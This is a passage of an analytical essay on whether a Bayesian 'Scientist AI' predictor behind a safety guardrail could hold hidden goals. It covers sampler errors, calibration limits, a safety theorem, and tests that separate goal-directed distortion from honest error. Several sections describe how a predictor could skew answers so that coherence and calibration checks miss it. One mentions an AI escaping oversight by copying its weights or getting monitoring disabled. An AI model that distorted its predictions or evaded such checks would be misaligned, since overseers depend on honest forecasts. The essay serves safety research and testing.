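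*A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks* (Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to sample the strengths of the causal effects along with the arrows. The typical error in an arrow's probability was 0.015 for three variables and 0.018 for five. Two competing methods, DiBS and BCD Nets, had errors between 0.21 and 0.33. In the town, only graph 1 has an arrow from the chemical to illness. An error of 0.018 in that arrow's probability would move the average by 0.007. DiBS's typical error with five variables, 0.315, would move it by about 0.13, enough to lower it from 0.60 to 0.47 and change the guardrail's decision.

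A shortcut in another successor, VBG, can bias both the graph weights and the answers under each graph. Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues (2022) presented VBG in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes*. It learns one set of effect strengths and reuses it across graphs, but the right strength of an arrow can depend on which other arrows are present. In the town, the chemical would seem to have a strong effect in a graph that ignored the weather, and perhaps no effect in one where heat also caused illness. A shared strength has to be a compromise between the two. VBG also uses these strengths to score the graphs, so errors in them can alter the weights too. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suspect that this biased their results. They also gave the data only a tenth of their normal influence, because the sampler otherwise tended to settle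 on a single graph.

VBG came fairly close to the exact posterior on five variables, although BCD Nets and another successor, JSP-GFN, came closer. Lahlou and colleagues had found a GFlowNet closer than BCD Nets, so a sampler's accuracy on one set of test problems may not carry over to another. With 20 variables, VBG recovered the true graph better than JSP-GFN did, but it fell behind other methods with 50. JSP-GFN did not do well with 20 or 50 variables, possibly because larger values in the data made its training unstable.

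More data can make a learned sampler less accurate, even though it makes the exact posterior more certain. With a large dataset, adding a single arrow can change a graph's score enormously, and the network reproduces such sharp differences poorly. Dividing the logarithms of the scores by a constant makes training easier but flattens the target distribution. In the town example, dividing them by two would lower graph 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.42 and the average to 0.57.

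DAG-GFlowNet also scored below the exact posterior on data from real experiments. Deleu and colleagues used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells under nine conditions, six of which were interventions. They measured how often a method ranked an arrow in the accepted graph above one absent from it. Other researchers had calculated a score of 0.816 for the exact posterior, and DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700. An older sampler, which moves between graphs by small random changes, scored 0.665. The accepted graph may be incomplete, so the shortfall from 0.816 is better evidence about approximation than the scores are about biology.

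### Missed graphs

Exploration matters so much because a sampler can't correct its probability for a graph it is never trained on. With five variables, leaving out exploration raised the divergence of whole-path training about five-hundredfold. On another protein dataset, 1,000 samples from BCD Nets contained only two different graphs, while DAG-GFlowNet's contained many more.

If a sampler visits graph 1 too rarely in the town example and gives it a weight of 0.2, the average falls to 0.48 and the guardrail allows the chemical. This can happen even if no part of the system favours that result. For example, the sampler might have found graphs 2 and 3 early in training and rarely tried graph 1 afterwards. If a developer then trained the direct answer on these samples, it would also settle at 0.48, and the network would be self-consistent.

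The usual check on larger problems can miss this fault. Twenty variables allow about 10^72 graphs, so Deleu couldn't calculate the exact posterior. Instead, Deleu drew 1,000 graphs from the sampler and found that their log sampling probabilities rose approximately in step with their log scores. But this check covers only graphs that the sampler produces, as Deleu acknowledges. Suppose the town's sampler never drew graph 1 and gave graphs 2 and 3 weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio between those weights would be exactly right, so the sampler would pass the check perfectly while returning 0.4.

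Comparing the samples with the true graph doesn't solve the problem either. If graph 2 were true, a sampler that always returned graph 2 would get a perfect score, even though it would answer 0.4 when the evidence supports 0.60.

A sampler can also miss a graph because its data lack a necessary variable. DAG-GFlowNet assumes that the records include every relevant variable. If the town never recorded temperatures, the sampler couldn't represent graph 3. Dividing that graph's weight between graphs 1 and 2 in proportion to their existing weights would raise the average to 0.65. This error makes the guardrail more cautious, whereas visiting graph 1 too rarely makes it less cautious.

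### Why honest errors can follow harm

These errors would be easier to tell from a goal if they were unrelated to what was at stake. But harmful events differ from harmless ones in ways that affect learning:

- **Harmful events are rare.** If a poisoning has a probability of 1 in 1,000 each week, 150 weeks of records will contain no poisoning 86% of the time.
- **People avoid actions they expect to be harmful.** Records of dangerous interventions are therefore scarcer than records of safe ones, and the few that exist may come from unusual situations such as accidents.

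When data are scarce, the exact posterior depends more on the prior. The exact average accounts for this, so scarcity doesn't make the posterior wrong. The network's approximation develops errors because training includes fewer questions of this kind. If a question like the town's appears once in 10,000 training examples, an error on it adds only a ten-thousandth of its penalty to the average penalty that training reduces.

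The penalty for understating a rare harm can also be small. Under squared error, returning 0.48 when the true probability is 0.60 adds 0.0144 to the expected penalty. Returning 0.001 when it is 0.01 adds only 0.00008, although it understates the risk tenfold. A logarithmic penalty treats the two errors more evenly, adding about 0.029 for the first and 0.014 for the second. The developer's choice of penalty can therefore determine how accurately the network estimates small risks.

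When learning is weak, a network may return something close to the prior. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, studied networks in which one part summarises a dataset and another turns the summary into a posterior. Early in training, the summary may contain almost no information about some unknown quantity. The second part learns to ignore the uninformative summary values, so the first part gets almost no signal for improving them. Training can stall near this point for a long time, and meanwhile the network returns roughly the prior for that quantity.

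In one experiment, networks were trained on 10,000 simulated datasets from a model of human decision-making. For two of the seven unknown quantities, the networks' estimates stayed about as spread out as the prior for thousands of training steps. How long this lasted varied with the random starting point, which is one reason to retrain a network from a new starting point before suspecting a goal. Training the networks to also predict the average value of each unknown quantity removed the delay.

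The experiments didn't involve causal graphs or rare harms, so applying the result to the Scientist AI is an inference. But the same process could affect a network trained on few dangerous interventions. It might learn to use records about common, mild effects and ignore the faint signs of a severe one. If the prior treated most actions as safe, the network would understate severe risks in particular, and the errors would look like an attempt to get dangerous actions approved.

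### What a calibration test can miss

A natural check is to compare the network's probabilities with what happens. A network is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.48 happen 48% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The exact posterior is calibrated when its assumptions are right, but a network that has learned almost nothing from the data can be calibrated too.

Suppose 1,000 towns are considering a chemical. It is harmful in 200 of them, where the probability of illness would be 0.8, and harmless in the other 800, where it would be 0.4. Each town's records are good enough to determine which case applies. A network that ignored the records and returned 0.48 for every town would be perfectly calibrated, because illness would follow in about 480 of the 1,000 towns (160 + 320). A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would then approve the chemical everywhere, including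 the 200 towns where it is harmful.

Olischläger and colleagues point out that the prior itself is perfectly calibrated. In their experiment with a model of eye movements, an additional training target made estimates of two poorly learned quantities more accurate but left the calibration error about the same, so a calibration test would barely have detected the fault or its repair. They recommend also checking whether the network's internal summary contains information about every unknown quantity. For simulated images of gravitational lenses, the weakest correlation between the summary and the unknown quantities was 0.61 in one ordinary network and 0.73 in another, and the improved training raised it to at least 0.87. Their version of this check needs a trusted estimate of each quantity for comparison, so it is easiest to use where another method can already calculate the posterior.

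Calibration is difficult to test when harms are rare. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.01 from one of 0.005 by two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparable cases. A guardrail also removes some of the evidence, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done. If the Predictor wrongly gave harmless actions a 0.60 probability of harm and the guardrail blocked them, real-world outcomes would never reveal the mistake. Developers can let every action go ahead in a simulation, but that tests calibration only for the kinds of harm they thought to simulate.

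## How a goal could change the answers

A goal could lower the network's answer for the town from 0.60 to 0.48 in two ways. One is an outcome tilt, in which the network gives illness a lower probability because its goal disfavours illness, much as a hopeful patient underestimates the risk of an operation. The other is a strategic report, in which the network returns 0.48 because of what that number will cause, such as the guardrail approving the chemical.

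The same preference can push the answer in opposite directions. Suppose the network's goal is for the town to stay healthy. An outcome tilt lowers the stated probability of illness, so the guardrail lets the chemical through. A strategic report would keep the answer at 0.5 or above so that the guardrail blocks the chemical. A low answer could therefore come from a preference for health or for getting the chemical approved.

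### Favouring an outcome

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a classifier trained in the standard way to fit its data has no preference, but giving one class double weight creates one. Doubling a class's weight doubles its odds, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds. A developer could produce the prediction of 0.48 for the town by giving each week without illness 1.625 times the weight of a week with illness. Developers sometimes reweight data for ordinary reasons, such as balancing rare and common classes, so a preference in this sense doesn't require a plan.

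The general formula comes from trading accuracy against a preference. Let y be 1 if illness is high and 0 if it isn't. P(y) is the honest probability, u(y) is how much the goal favours each outcome, and k is the strength of the goal. Suppose the network's answer Q maximises this quantity:

k × (average of u under Q) - (sum over y of Q(y) × ln(Q(y)/P(y)))

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q equals P and grows as they move apart. Write q for Q(1) and p for P(1). The slope of the whole expression as q changes is:

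k[u(1) - u(0)] - ln(q/(1 - q)) + ln(p/(1 - p))

The maximum is where the slope is zero, which gives:

ln(q/(1 - q)) = ln(p/(1 - p)) + k[u(1) - u(0)]

The goal therefore adds a constant to the log-odds. For any number of outcomes, the same calculation gives Q(y) proportional to P(y) × exp(k u(y)). A constant of -0.49 moves the town's answer from 0.60 to 0.48. It would also move 0.01 to 0.006 and 0.99 to 0.984.

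A real network with a preference might not follow this formula exactly. If we replaced the divergence above with a logarithmic penalty for wrong predictions, the same preference would still shift 0.60 by -0.49 but would shift 0.01 by only -0.40.

### Choosing an answer for its effects

If the goal is to get the chemical approved, a strategic network would change only the honest answers slightly above the 0.50 threshold, moving them to just below it. An answer of 0.499 gets the chemical approved just as 0.48 does, and it loses less accuracy. An outcome tilt of -0.49 instead shifts every answer, although it changes the guardrail's decision only when the honest answer is between 0.50 and about 0.62.

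Even a goal of accuracy could lead to inaccurate answers. Bengio (2025) warned in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a system trained to minimise its errors after deployment would have an incentive to bias its predictions so that engineers gave it more computing power. Bengio added in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that such a system might try to make the world simpler to predict. LawZero's design therefore trains the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data.

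Some strategic reports contain no error. If voters trust a forecaster enough, whichever candidate it names will win. Either forecast would be accurate, so a goal could determine which one the forecaster gives. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues identified a similar freedom in questions that assume something impossible. The conditional probability is undefined, and training does not favor any answer. They propose that the guardrail reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

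For self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues propose asking the Predictor what would happen if the system announced a particular number. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, then searches for a number that would still be correct once announced. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast, but say getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

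### Where the distortion can sit

A direct answer of 0.48 can come with several sets of supporting answers. The table lists the weights and per-graph answers for graphs 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| What the goal distorts | Direct answer | Graph weights | Answers under each graph | Network's own average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the direct answer | 0.48 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 | -0.49 |
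| Every answer about illness | 0.48 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.50 | -0.08 |
| The graph weights | 0.48 | 0.20, 0.48, 0.32 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| The mechanism in graph 1 | 0.48 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.56, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Whole scenarios | 0.48 | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.71, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.48 | 0 |

A distortion is easiest to detect when it affects only the direct answer. If the network instead applies the same tilt of -0.49 to every question about illness, the per-graph answers fall along with the direct one, and most of the residual disappears. The remaining -0.08 is no larger than the average inconsistency that Potash measured in GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model in that test.

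If the direct answer follows from distorted graph weights or from a distorted mechanism in one graph, the distortion leaves no residual. A sampler that visits graph 1 too rarely can produce the same distorted weights.

The last row applies the tilt to whole scenarios, which are combinations of a graph and an outcome. The honest probability of "graph 1 is right and illness is high" is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. The tilt multiplies this and the probabilities of the other two scenarios with high illness by exp(-0.49), or about 0.615, then rescales all six probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of graph 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.45 because high illness is most likely under that graph. The result is still a probability distribution, so the answers obey the law of total probability. A preference that acts on whole scenarios therefore gives coherent answers even if the AI makes no effort to hide it.

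A coherence test can therefore detect a goal that affects some of the seven answers and not others, but misses one that affects them all consistently. Bengio and colleagues argue that a chain of reasoning can't be plausible at each step and harmful in its conclusion without a penalty in training. In the last row, though, the steps agree perfectly with each other, so any penalty has to come from comparing them with the evidence, which may not sharply distinguish a weight of 0.45 from 0.50.

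A distortion can also appear only under rare conditions. The network might distort its answer only when a question concerns one particular chemical, or when the honest answer is just above the guardrail's threshold. If ten questions in a million meet the condition, a tester who draws 1,000 questions at random has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

### What a distortion costs in training

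Training penalises a distortion whether or not a goal caused it. The cost of 0.029 given earlier for answering 0.48 instead of 0.60 under a logarithmic penalty comes from this sum:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.48) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.52) = 0.134 - 0.105 = 0.029

The penalty for a strategic report of 0.499 would be only about 0.020 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). For a rare harm with a probability of 0.01, the penalty for a tilt of -0.49 is about 0.001 nats.

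If the network distorts ten queries in a million by this amount, its average penalty rises by 0.029 × 10/1,000,000, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The penalty on a single question varies with whether the outcome occurs, and its standard deviation is about 0.2 when the honest answer is 0.60. A developer who looked only at the average penalty would need about two trillion such questions to detect the rise at two standard errors. Comparing the network's answers with exact ones would reveal the distortion much faster, but only if the comparison included the affected questions.

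Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to give substantial weight to the guardrail's questions. Suppose these questions carry a tenth of the total weight, and the network distorts 1% of them. The average penalty then rises by 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ nats, a hundred times the previous rise. This would strengthen the training signal against the distortion, though the rise is still small.

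### Why dangerous networks might be rare

Training might not remove a distortion that it penalizes only slightly, but the small penalty doesn't explain why the distortion would arise. Bengio compares getting such a distortion by chance to winning at Go with random moves. If about one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to beat a reasonable opponent, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio argues that networks whose errors happen to serve a difficult goal similarly make up an exponentially small share of all possible networks.

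Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Suppose severely harming 100 healthy users takes 100 harmful replies to each, and the guardrail has to misjudge every reply as safe. If one network in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The one-in-100 figure is illustrative, and the safety theorem in the same paper doesn't assume independence.

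The theorem starts from a particular harm, such as severe illness among the chatbot's users, and a limit on how much the system may raise its log-odds compared with always withholding its answers. A network is dangerous if it would exceed the limit even with the guardrail in place. The theorem then groups networks into loss bands, each containing networks with nearly the same training penalty. Two quantities determine the bound:

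- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any loss band before training, when the networks' weights are random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

At every step of training:

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within any band, the fraction of dangerous networks starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed R_shell × C_bad either. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most 10⁻⁹. If C_bad were 10¹² instead, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

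The theorem assumes that C_bad exists, and the argument that it is small is informal. Consequence invariance prevents training from selecting networks for the effects of their answers, but training could still favour dangerous networks by accident if they shared a property that affects training, such as unusually steep or flat slopes in the penalty. Bengio and colleagues expect such accidents to have limited effect, because nothing in the training process identifies which networks are dangerous.

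The claim about R_shell is stronger than it may seem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do except by incredible luck. A typical random network is incompetent and has a high training penalty, but R_shell also covers networks that predict as well as a trained one. Random weights would almost never produce such a network, and any they did produce would be highly capable. The incompetence of ordinary random networks is therefore poor evidence about how many of these capable networks are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs dangerous networks to be rare at every level of loss.

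### One feature, many errors

The most serious problem with the figure of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ is that a neural network doesn't make each error independently. It reuses internal features across questions, which lets it answer questions that weren't in its training data. If one feature represents how dangerous a chatbot's reply is, a fault in that feature could lower the answers for all 10,000 replies at once. Suppose one network in a million has such a fault. Then at least 10⁻⁶ of networks make all 10,000 errors, and requiring more errors of the same kind doesn't reduce that fraction.

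Training corrects broad faults more easily. If the guardrail's questions carry a tenth of the training weight and a fault adds 0.029 nats to the penalty on each of them, the average penalty rises by 0.0029 nats, which is 10,000 times the rise from ten distorted queries in a million. Bengio and colleagues point out that broad errors tend to move a network into a different loss band, while only a few of the possible patterns of narrow errors would support a single harmful plan. A dangerous fault would have to be simple enough to arise by accident but narrow enough to add little to the average penalty. A feature that responded only when the guardrail was about to make a close decision might meet both conditions, but nobody has shown how often such features arise.

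Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor to keep no memory between questions, which prevents plans that depend on remembering earlier answers. But the same weights process every question, so a shared feature could still coordinate the answers.

An appendix to the 2026 paper analyses correlated errors more carefully. In its simplest case, a network's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension for each query. With a billion dimensions and 10,000 critical queries, the critical queries get one part in 100,000 of the total squared error on average. The chance that they get at least twice that share is below 10⁻⁸³⁸. With only ten critical queries, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.14, which doesn't rule out their share doubling by chance.

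Real networks' errors don't point in random directions, so the full analysis adds terms for how many error patterns could produce the harm, how far random initialisation favours them, and how well properties visible to training identify dangerous networks. Starting with answers near 0.5 helps, because an untrained network will then overestimate most rare harms. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that the rarity can "collapse" if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which a network can change a great deal with almost no rise in its penalty. The ten distorted queries are a small example, since they can reverse ten guardrail decisions while raising the penalty by only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

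### Harms that need only one mistake

The coordination argument doesn't cover the town's chemical, because one answer of 0.48 instead of 0.60 is enough to get it approved, and a random network could easily return 0.48. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, because they require either many errors or very large ones.

Some severe harms may not fit that restriction. One of the paper's examples is an AI system escaping human oversight by copying its weights to an external server or persuading its operators to disable monitoring. Bengio and colleagues argue that this takes many coordinated misjudgements. That is probably true in a well-secured data centre, but in a badly secured one a single approved file transfer might be enough. Once monitoring is off, the guardrail's later answers no longer matter. The number of critical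 queries therefore depends on the other safeguards as well as on the harm.

### Hidden agendas and the length of a theory

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues made a different argument, about the theories that the Predictor averages over. A theory of the world might include a hidden agenda as well as an explanation of the data, but each extra bit needed to describe the agenda halves the theory's prior probability. A ten-bit agenda makes the theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable, and elaborate agendas would take many more bits. Working out a long-term plan also carries a penalty, because it uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions elsewhere.

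Averaging over theories strengthens this argument. Suppose the only alternative to an honest theory is the same theory with an agenda that takes ten more bits to describe, and both fit the data equally well. The version with the agenda gets a weight of about 0.001. If the honest version assigns a danger a probability of 0.60 and the other assigns it 0, the average is 0.5994. A theory with a small weight can't lower the average enough to hide a danger that the other theories predict.

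The number of possible agendas weakens the prior penalty against them. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, and if every one encoded an agenda, their combined prior weight would equal that of the honest theory. The effect should be much smaller than this suggests, because most strings wouldn't encode a working agenda and different agendas would often push the answer in different directions. A short agenda could also overcome its penalty by fitting the data better. Over 100 records, a theory makes up a factor of 1,024 if it gives each record a probability about 7% higher. Theories do need to describe agents, because people with goals wrote much of the data, but a theory can describe an agent's goals without making predictions that serve those goals. It's unclear why a hidden agenda would improve the fit.

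A more basic limit is that the prior applies to theories, not to the weights of the network that approximates the average. A trained network could have a goal that none of its theories contain, and the 1,024-fold penalty wouldn't apply to that goal. The computational penalty might apply, but a rule that lowers ten answers in a million by 0.49 requires very little computation.

Bengio and colleagues accept this distinction. They argue that if a theory involving a malicious agent dominated the posterior, people could find it by asking the system to explain the data, and the honest forecast would include the agent's likely harms. They treat a malicious process hidden in the weights as a departure from the posterior, so protection against it has to come from the coordination argument.

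### What the safety case leaves unproven

Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly calculate R_shell or C_bad in practice, or has yet formally established that R_shell is small for a specific harm. They propose searching for dangerous networks within narrow loss bands, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't prove it. They suggest that adding noise during training might reduce C_bad, though this also needs study.

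The paper offers a fallback argument that doesn't depend on either quantity. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and the guarded system should then become as safe as one that used the posterior. This argument doesn't cover the intermediate networks produced during training. It also assumes that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Developers have to check this for each deployment, because many answers that each raise the risk by an acceptable amount could together raise it by an unacceptable amount.

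Another gap is that the Explainer can only report beliefs it can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold others, but argue that a goal based on them would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to be dangerous, so the problem again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

The guarantee also requires training the network from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing language model would lose the guarantee, because such a model may already have goals from its earlier training. LawZero still plans to try fine-tuning because it is much cheaper, and hopes to show by experiment that fine-tuning makes models more honest. Bengio expects that the mathematics won't apply to the early versions, including the first guardrails.

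## Testing whether errors favour particular outcomes

If a goal favours some outcomes over others, the network's errors should depend on how good or bad the outcome is. A tester can look for this by asking two questions that have the same correct answer but concern outcomes of different value.

### Matched pairs

To make a matched pair from the town's question, the tester keeps the records, the three possible graphs and the sentence structure, but replaces "high illness" with a harmless outcome, such as "many herons on the riverbank". If the evidence about both outcomes is identical, the correct answer to both questions is 0.60. The tester then subtracts the log-odds of the heron answer from the log-odds of the illness answer. Answers of 0.48 for illness and 0.60 for herons give a difference of -0.49.

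The tester needs to know only that both questions have the same correct answer, not what that answer is. Errors unrelated to the outcome cancel out when the two answers are compared. For example, a sampler that visits graph 1 too rarely would return 0.48 for both illness and herons, so the difference would be zero. A matched pair can also expose a tilt on whole scenarios, even though such a tilt leaves all seven of the network's answers coherent, because it would lower the illness answer without changing the heron answer.

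A third version with a beneficial outcome is also useful. Suppose the network is bad at medical questions and gives answers too close to one half. It would then give probabilities below 0.60 for both "many people fall ill" and "many people recover". A preference for health would instead lower the first probability and raise the second.

### Keeping real-world knowledge out

Herons and illness are a poor pair in practice, because an honest network can use information about them that isn't in the records. In graph 2, reports of the outcome prompt the town to use the chemical, which is plausible for illness but far-fetched for herons. If the weight of graph 2 fell from 0.3 to 0.1 for herons, with the rest split between graphs 1 and 3 in their old proportions, the correct answer for herons would be 0.66. The honest answers for the two outcomes would then differ by -0.25 in log-odds, about half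 the effect the tester is looking for.

Current language models rely on this kind of knowledge. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with symbols in yes/no questions about causation, leaving the graph and the numbers unchanged. Across five small models, accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. The average fall was similar in nine much larger models, at 6.7 points. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but rose by 8.8 on questions about water. When the original questions already used made-up words, replacing those words with symbols made almost no difference on average.

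Invented names remove most of the outside knowledge, but they also remove any sign that an outcome is harmful, so the tester has to supply the harm in a definition. One version of the prompt might define a "dorvex week" as a week in which many people fall seriously ill, and the other as a week in which the river looks slightly greener. Even these definitions carry information, since serious outbreaks are rare. The prompt should therefore also state the prior probability of each graph and include the full table of records, so that the definition can't change the correct answer. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares judgments about meaningful names with judgments about random strings, but its prompts leave the probabilities unspecified, so there is no correct answer from which to calculate a signed error.

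Too much information can also spoil the test. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 language models about successes and failures. When the prompt stated the probability, every model repeated it and showed no directional error. A good pair supplies everything needed to calculate the answer but still requires the network to weigh the possibilities, for example by leaving several graphs possible.

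*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design. The researchers tell the model what several urns contain, the prior probability of each urn, the result of one public draw of a chip, and another person's report of a draw. They vary how they describe that person. Because they know the urns, the prior and the chips, they can calculate the exact answer at each stage.

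The same experiment shows why testers should count missing answers separately. The researchers treat an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to judge, and one model refused outright in nine of ten direct trials of one prompt. If a model often declines to discuss poisonings but not river colours, averaging its 0.5s with its other answers would create a difference between the two versions unrelated to its probability estimates. Dropping the 0.5s could also mislead, because the questions the model still answers may be unusual.

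### A regression for the remaining differences

Even a well-built pair can't equalise what the network learned in training. Harms are rare and data on dangerous actions are scarce, so a network may have had less practice with questions about illness than with questions about rivers. Across a large set of questions, a tester can try to account for this with a regression:

e = a + b × V + c₁ × L + c₂ × R + c₃ × D + c₄ × G + noise

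The signed error e is the log-odds of the network's answer minus the log-odds of the exact one. The other quantities are:

- **V, the value of the outcome:** for example -1 for a serious harm, 0 for something neutral and +1 for a benefit.
- **L, the exact probability,** in log-odds.
- **R, rarity:** how seldom outcomes of this kind appear in the training data.
- **D, data coverage:** how many training records involve similar interventions.
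- **G, uncertainty over graphs:** how much the answer varies from one possible graph to another.

The coefficient b measures how much the error changes with the value of the outcome when the other quantities stay the same. If the network's goal disfavours illness and lowers the predicted log-odds of illness by 0.49, b is +0.49, because V is -1 for illness. For G, the standard deviation of the per-graph answers works better than the entropy of the graph weights. In the town example, confusing graph 2 with graph 3 doesn't change the answer, because both give 0.4. That confusion raises the entropy but not the standard deviation, which is 0.2.

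Leaving out a control can make a network appear to have a preference it doesn't have. For example, a network might pull every probability towards one half, so that it returns 0.092 when the exact value is 0.01 and is correct at 0.5. Its error at 0.01 is +2.30 in log-odds. If 80% of the harmful outcomes in the test have a probability of 0.01 and the rest 0.5, while the neutral outcomes have the opposite mix, the average error is 1.84 for harmful outcomes and 0.46 for neutral ones. The network would appear to exaggerate harm, although its errors at each probability are the same for both. Comparing questions with equal exact probabilities removes this effect, but a straight-line control for L may not remove it entirely, because the pull follows a curve.

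The controls have to come from the exact calculation or the training data, not from the network's statements. Suppose a goal lowers the weight of graph 1 from 0.5 to 0.2 whenever the outcome is harmful. If the tester controlled for the weights that the network reports, those weights would account for the whole error, and b would be close to zero.

Regression also can't separate the effects of quantities that always vary together. If every harm in the test is rare and every rare outcome is harmful, the tester can't calculate whether the errors depend on harm or rarity. Invented outcomes help because the tester can decide by coin toss whether "dorvex" means an illness or a change of colour, and can make some harms common and some benefits rare. But the AI's earlier training on the word "illness" can still affect its errors. A nonzero b shows that errors depend on the outcome, but not whether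 a goal or uneven training caused this.

### Why asking for the opposite doesn't help

Passing a simpler check would not show whether an error is goal-directed. The check is to ask for the probability of illness and then, in a fresh session, for the probability of no illness, and see whether the answers sum to 1. A goal that disfavours illness and a sampler that neglects graph 1 both give 0.48 and 0.52. The general pull towards one half also passes, with average answers of 0.583 and 0.417.

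Complementary questions are the main instrument of OptimismBench. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 scenarios without stated probabilities and asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, of failure. Their score is:

skew = P(success) - (100 - P(failure))

with both answers in percent. They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored -5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored -7.7.

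However, the formula can't distinguish optimism from pessimism, because it adds the two answers and subtracts 100, and swapping them doesn't change the score. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores -15 and would count as pessimistic. A model that overestimated every chance of success by ten points and underestimated every chance of failure by ten would score zero. Cho and Koshiyama also report how far the average answers for success and for failure are from 50. Those distances would show the direction of a bias if the correct probabilities averaged 50, but the scenarios have no correct probabilities.

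The positive scores show that most of the models overstated whichever outcome the question named, or at least gave answers that summed to more than 100. Training after the initial language modelling strongly affected this sum, lowering it in all five pairs of Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared before and after such training, and raising it in all four pairs of Llama models. A warning about optimism moved GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points.

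Comparing the probabilities of an outcome and its complement could catch a goal that distorts only the question a guardrail normally uses. The network might give 0.48 for illness but still give 0.40 for no illness, because no guardrail uses the opposite question. The two probabilities would then sum to 0.88 instead of 1. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could produce the same gap of 0.12.

### How economists separate preference from error

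Professional economic forecasts are often biased. Two familiar explanations are that forecasters use their information badly, or that they use it well but consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. For example, an economist at a company that wants to avoid unsold stock may prefer to forecast growth slightly too low. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) develops a test to distinguish these explanations. It works backwards from the forecasts to how much worse one kind of error would have to be for the forecasts to be rational.

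Let e be the actual value minus the forecast. In the version later used for growth forecasts, the loss is α × e² when the forecast is too low and (1 - α) × e² when it is too high. If α is 0.5, errors of the same size produce the same loss in either direction. If α is 0.4, a forecast that is too high produces one and a half times the loss of one that is too low by the same amount.

In the simplest case, the estimate of α is the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high. If a forecaster was too high by a total of 40 points over the years and too low by a total of 60, α is 0.4. Some value of α can explain any average bias, so a single estimate proves nothing. The test therefore estimates α in several ways, each using something the forecaster already knew, such as recent growth or the previous error. If the forecaster is rational and has a stable loss function,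 the estimates should be about the same. If no single value fits, either the forecaster failed to use some of what it knew or the assumed form of the loss function is wrong.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2008) applied the test in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* to 108 people who had forecast US output growth for at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 forecast too low on average. When the test treated forecasting too high and too low as equally bad, it rejected rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters at the 5% level. When it allowed one to be worse than the other, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the preference needed to explain the errors was modest.

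In a smaller survey that recorded where forecasters worked, academics had estimates closer to 0.5 than forecasters in banking and industry. At the 10% level, the test rejected the joint hypothesis that a forecaster was rational and weighted over- and under-prediction equally for six of the 15 bankers and none of the six academics. This fits the idea that forecasts reflect how errors affect the forecaster's employer, although the groups are tiny. Elliott and colleagues also caution that their test has weak power with such short records, so a forecaster who passes may still be using information badly.

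They found the older tests less reliable, because a bias from unequal costs can cancel a bias from bad forecasting. In their calculations, the tests could almost entirely miss inefficiencies as large as 3.5 standard errors, and a fully rational forecaster with strongly unequal costs could fail them up to 90% of the time.

The method carries over neatly to probabilities. Let the actual value be 1 if illness is high and 0 if it isn't, let p be the honest probability and let q be the answer. The expected cost is:

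α × p × (1 - q)² + (1 - α) × (1 - p) × q²

Setting the slope to zero gives:

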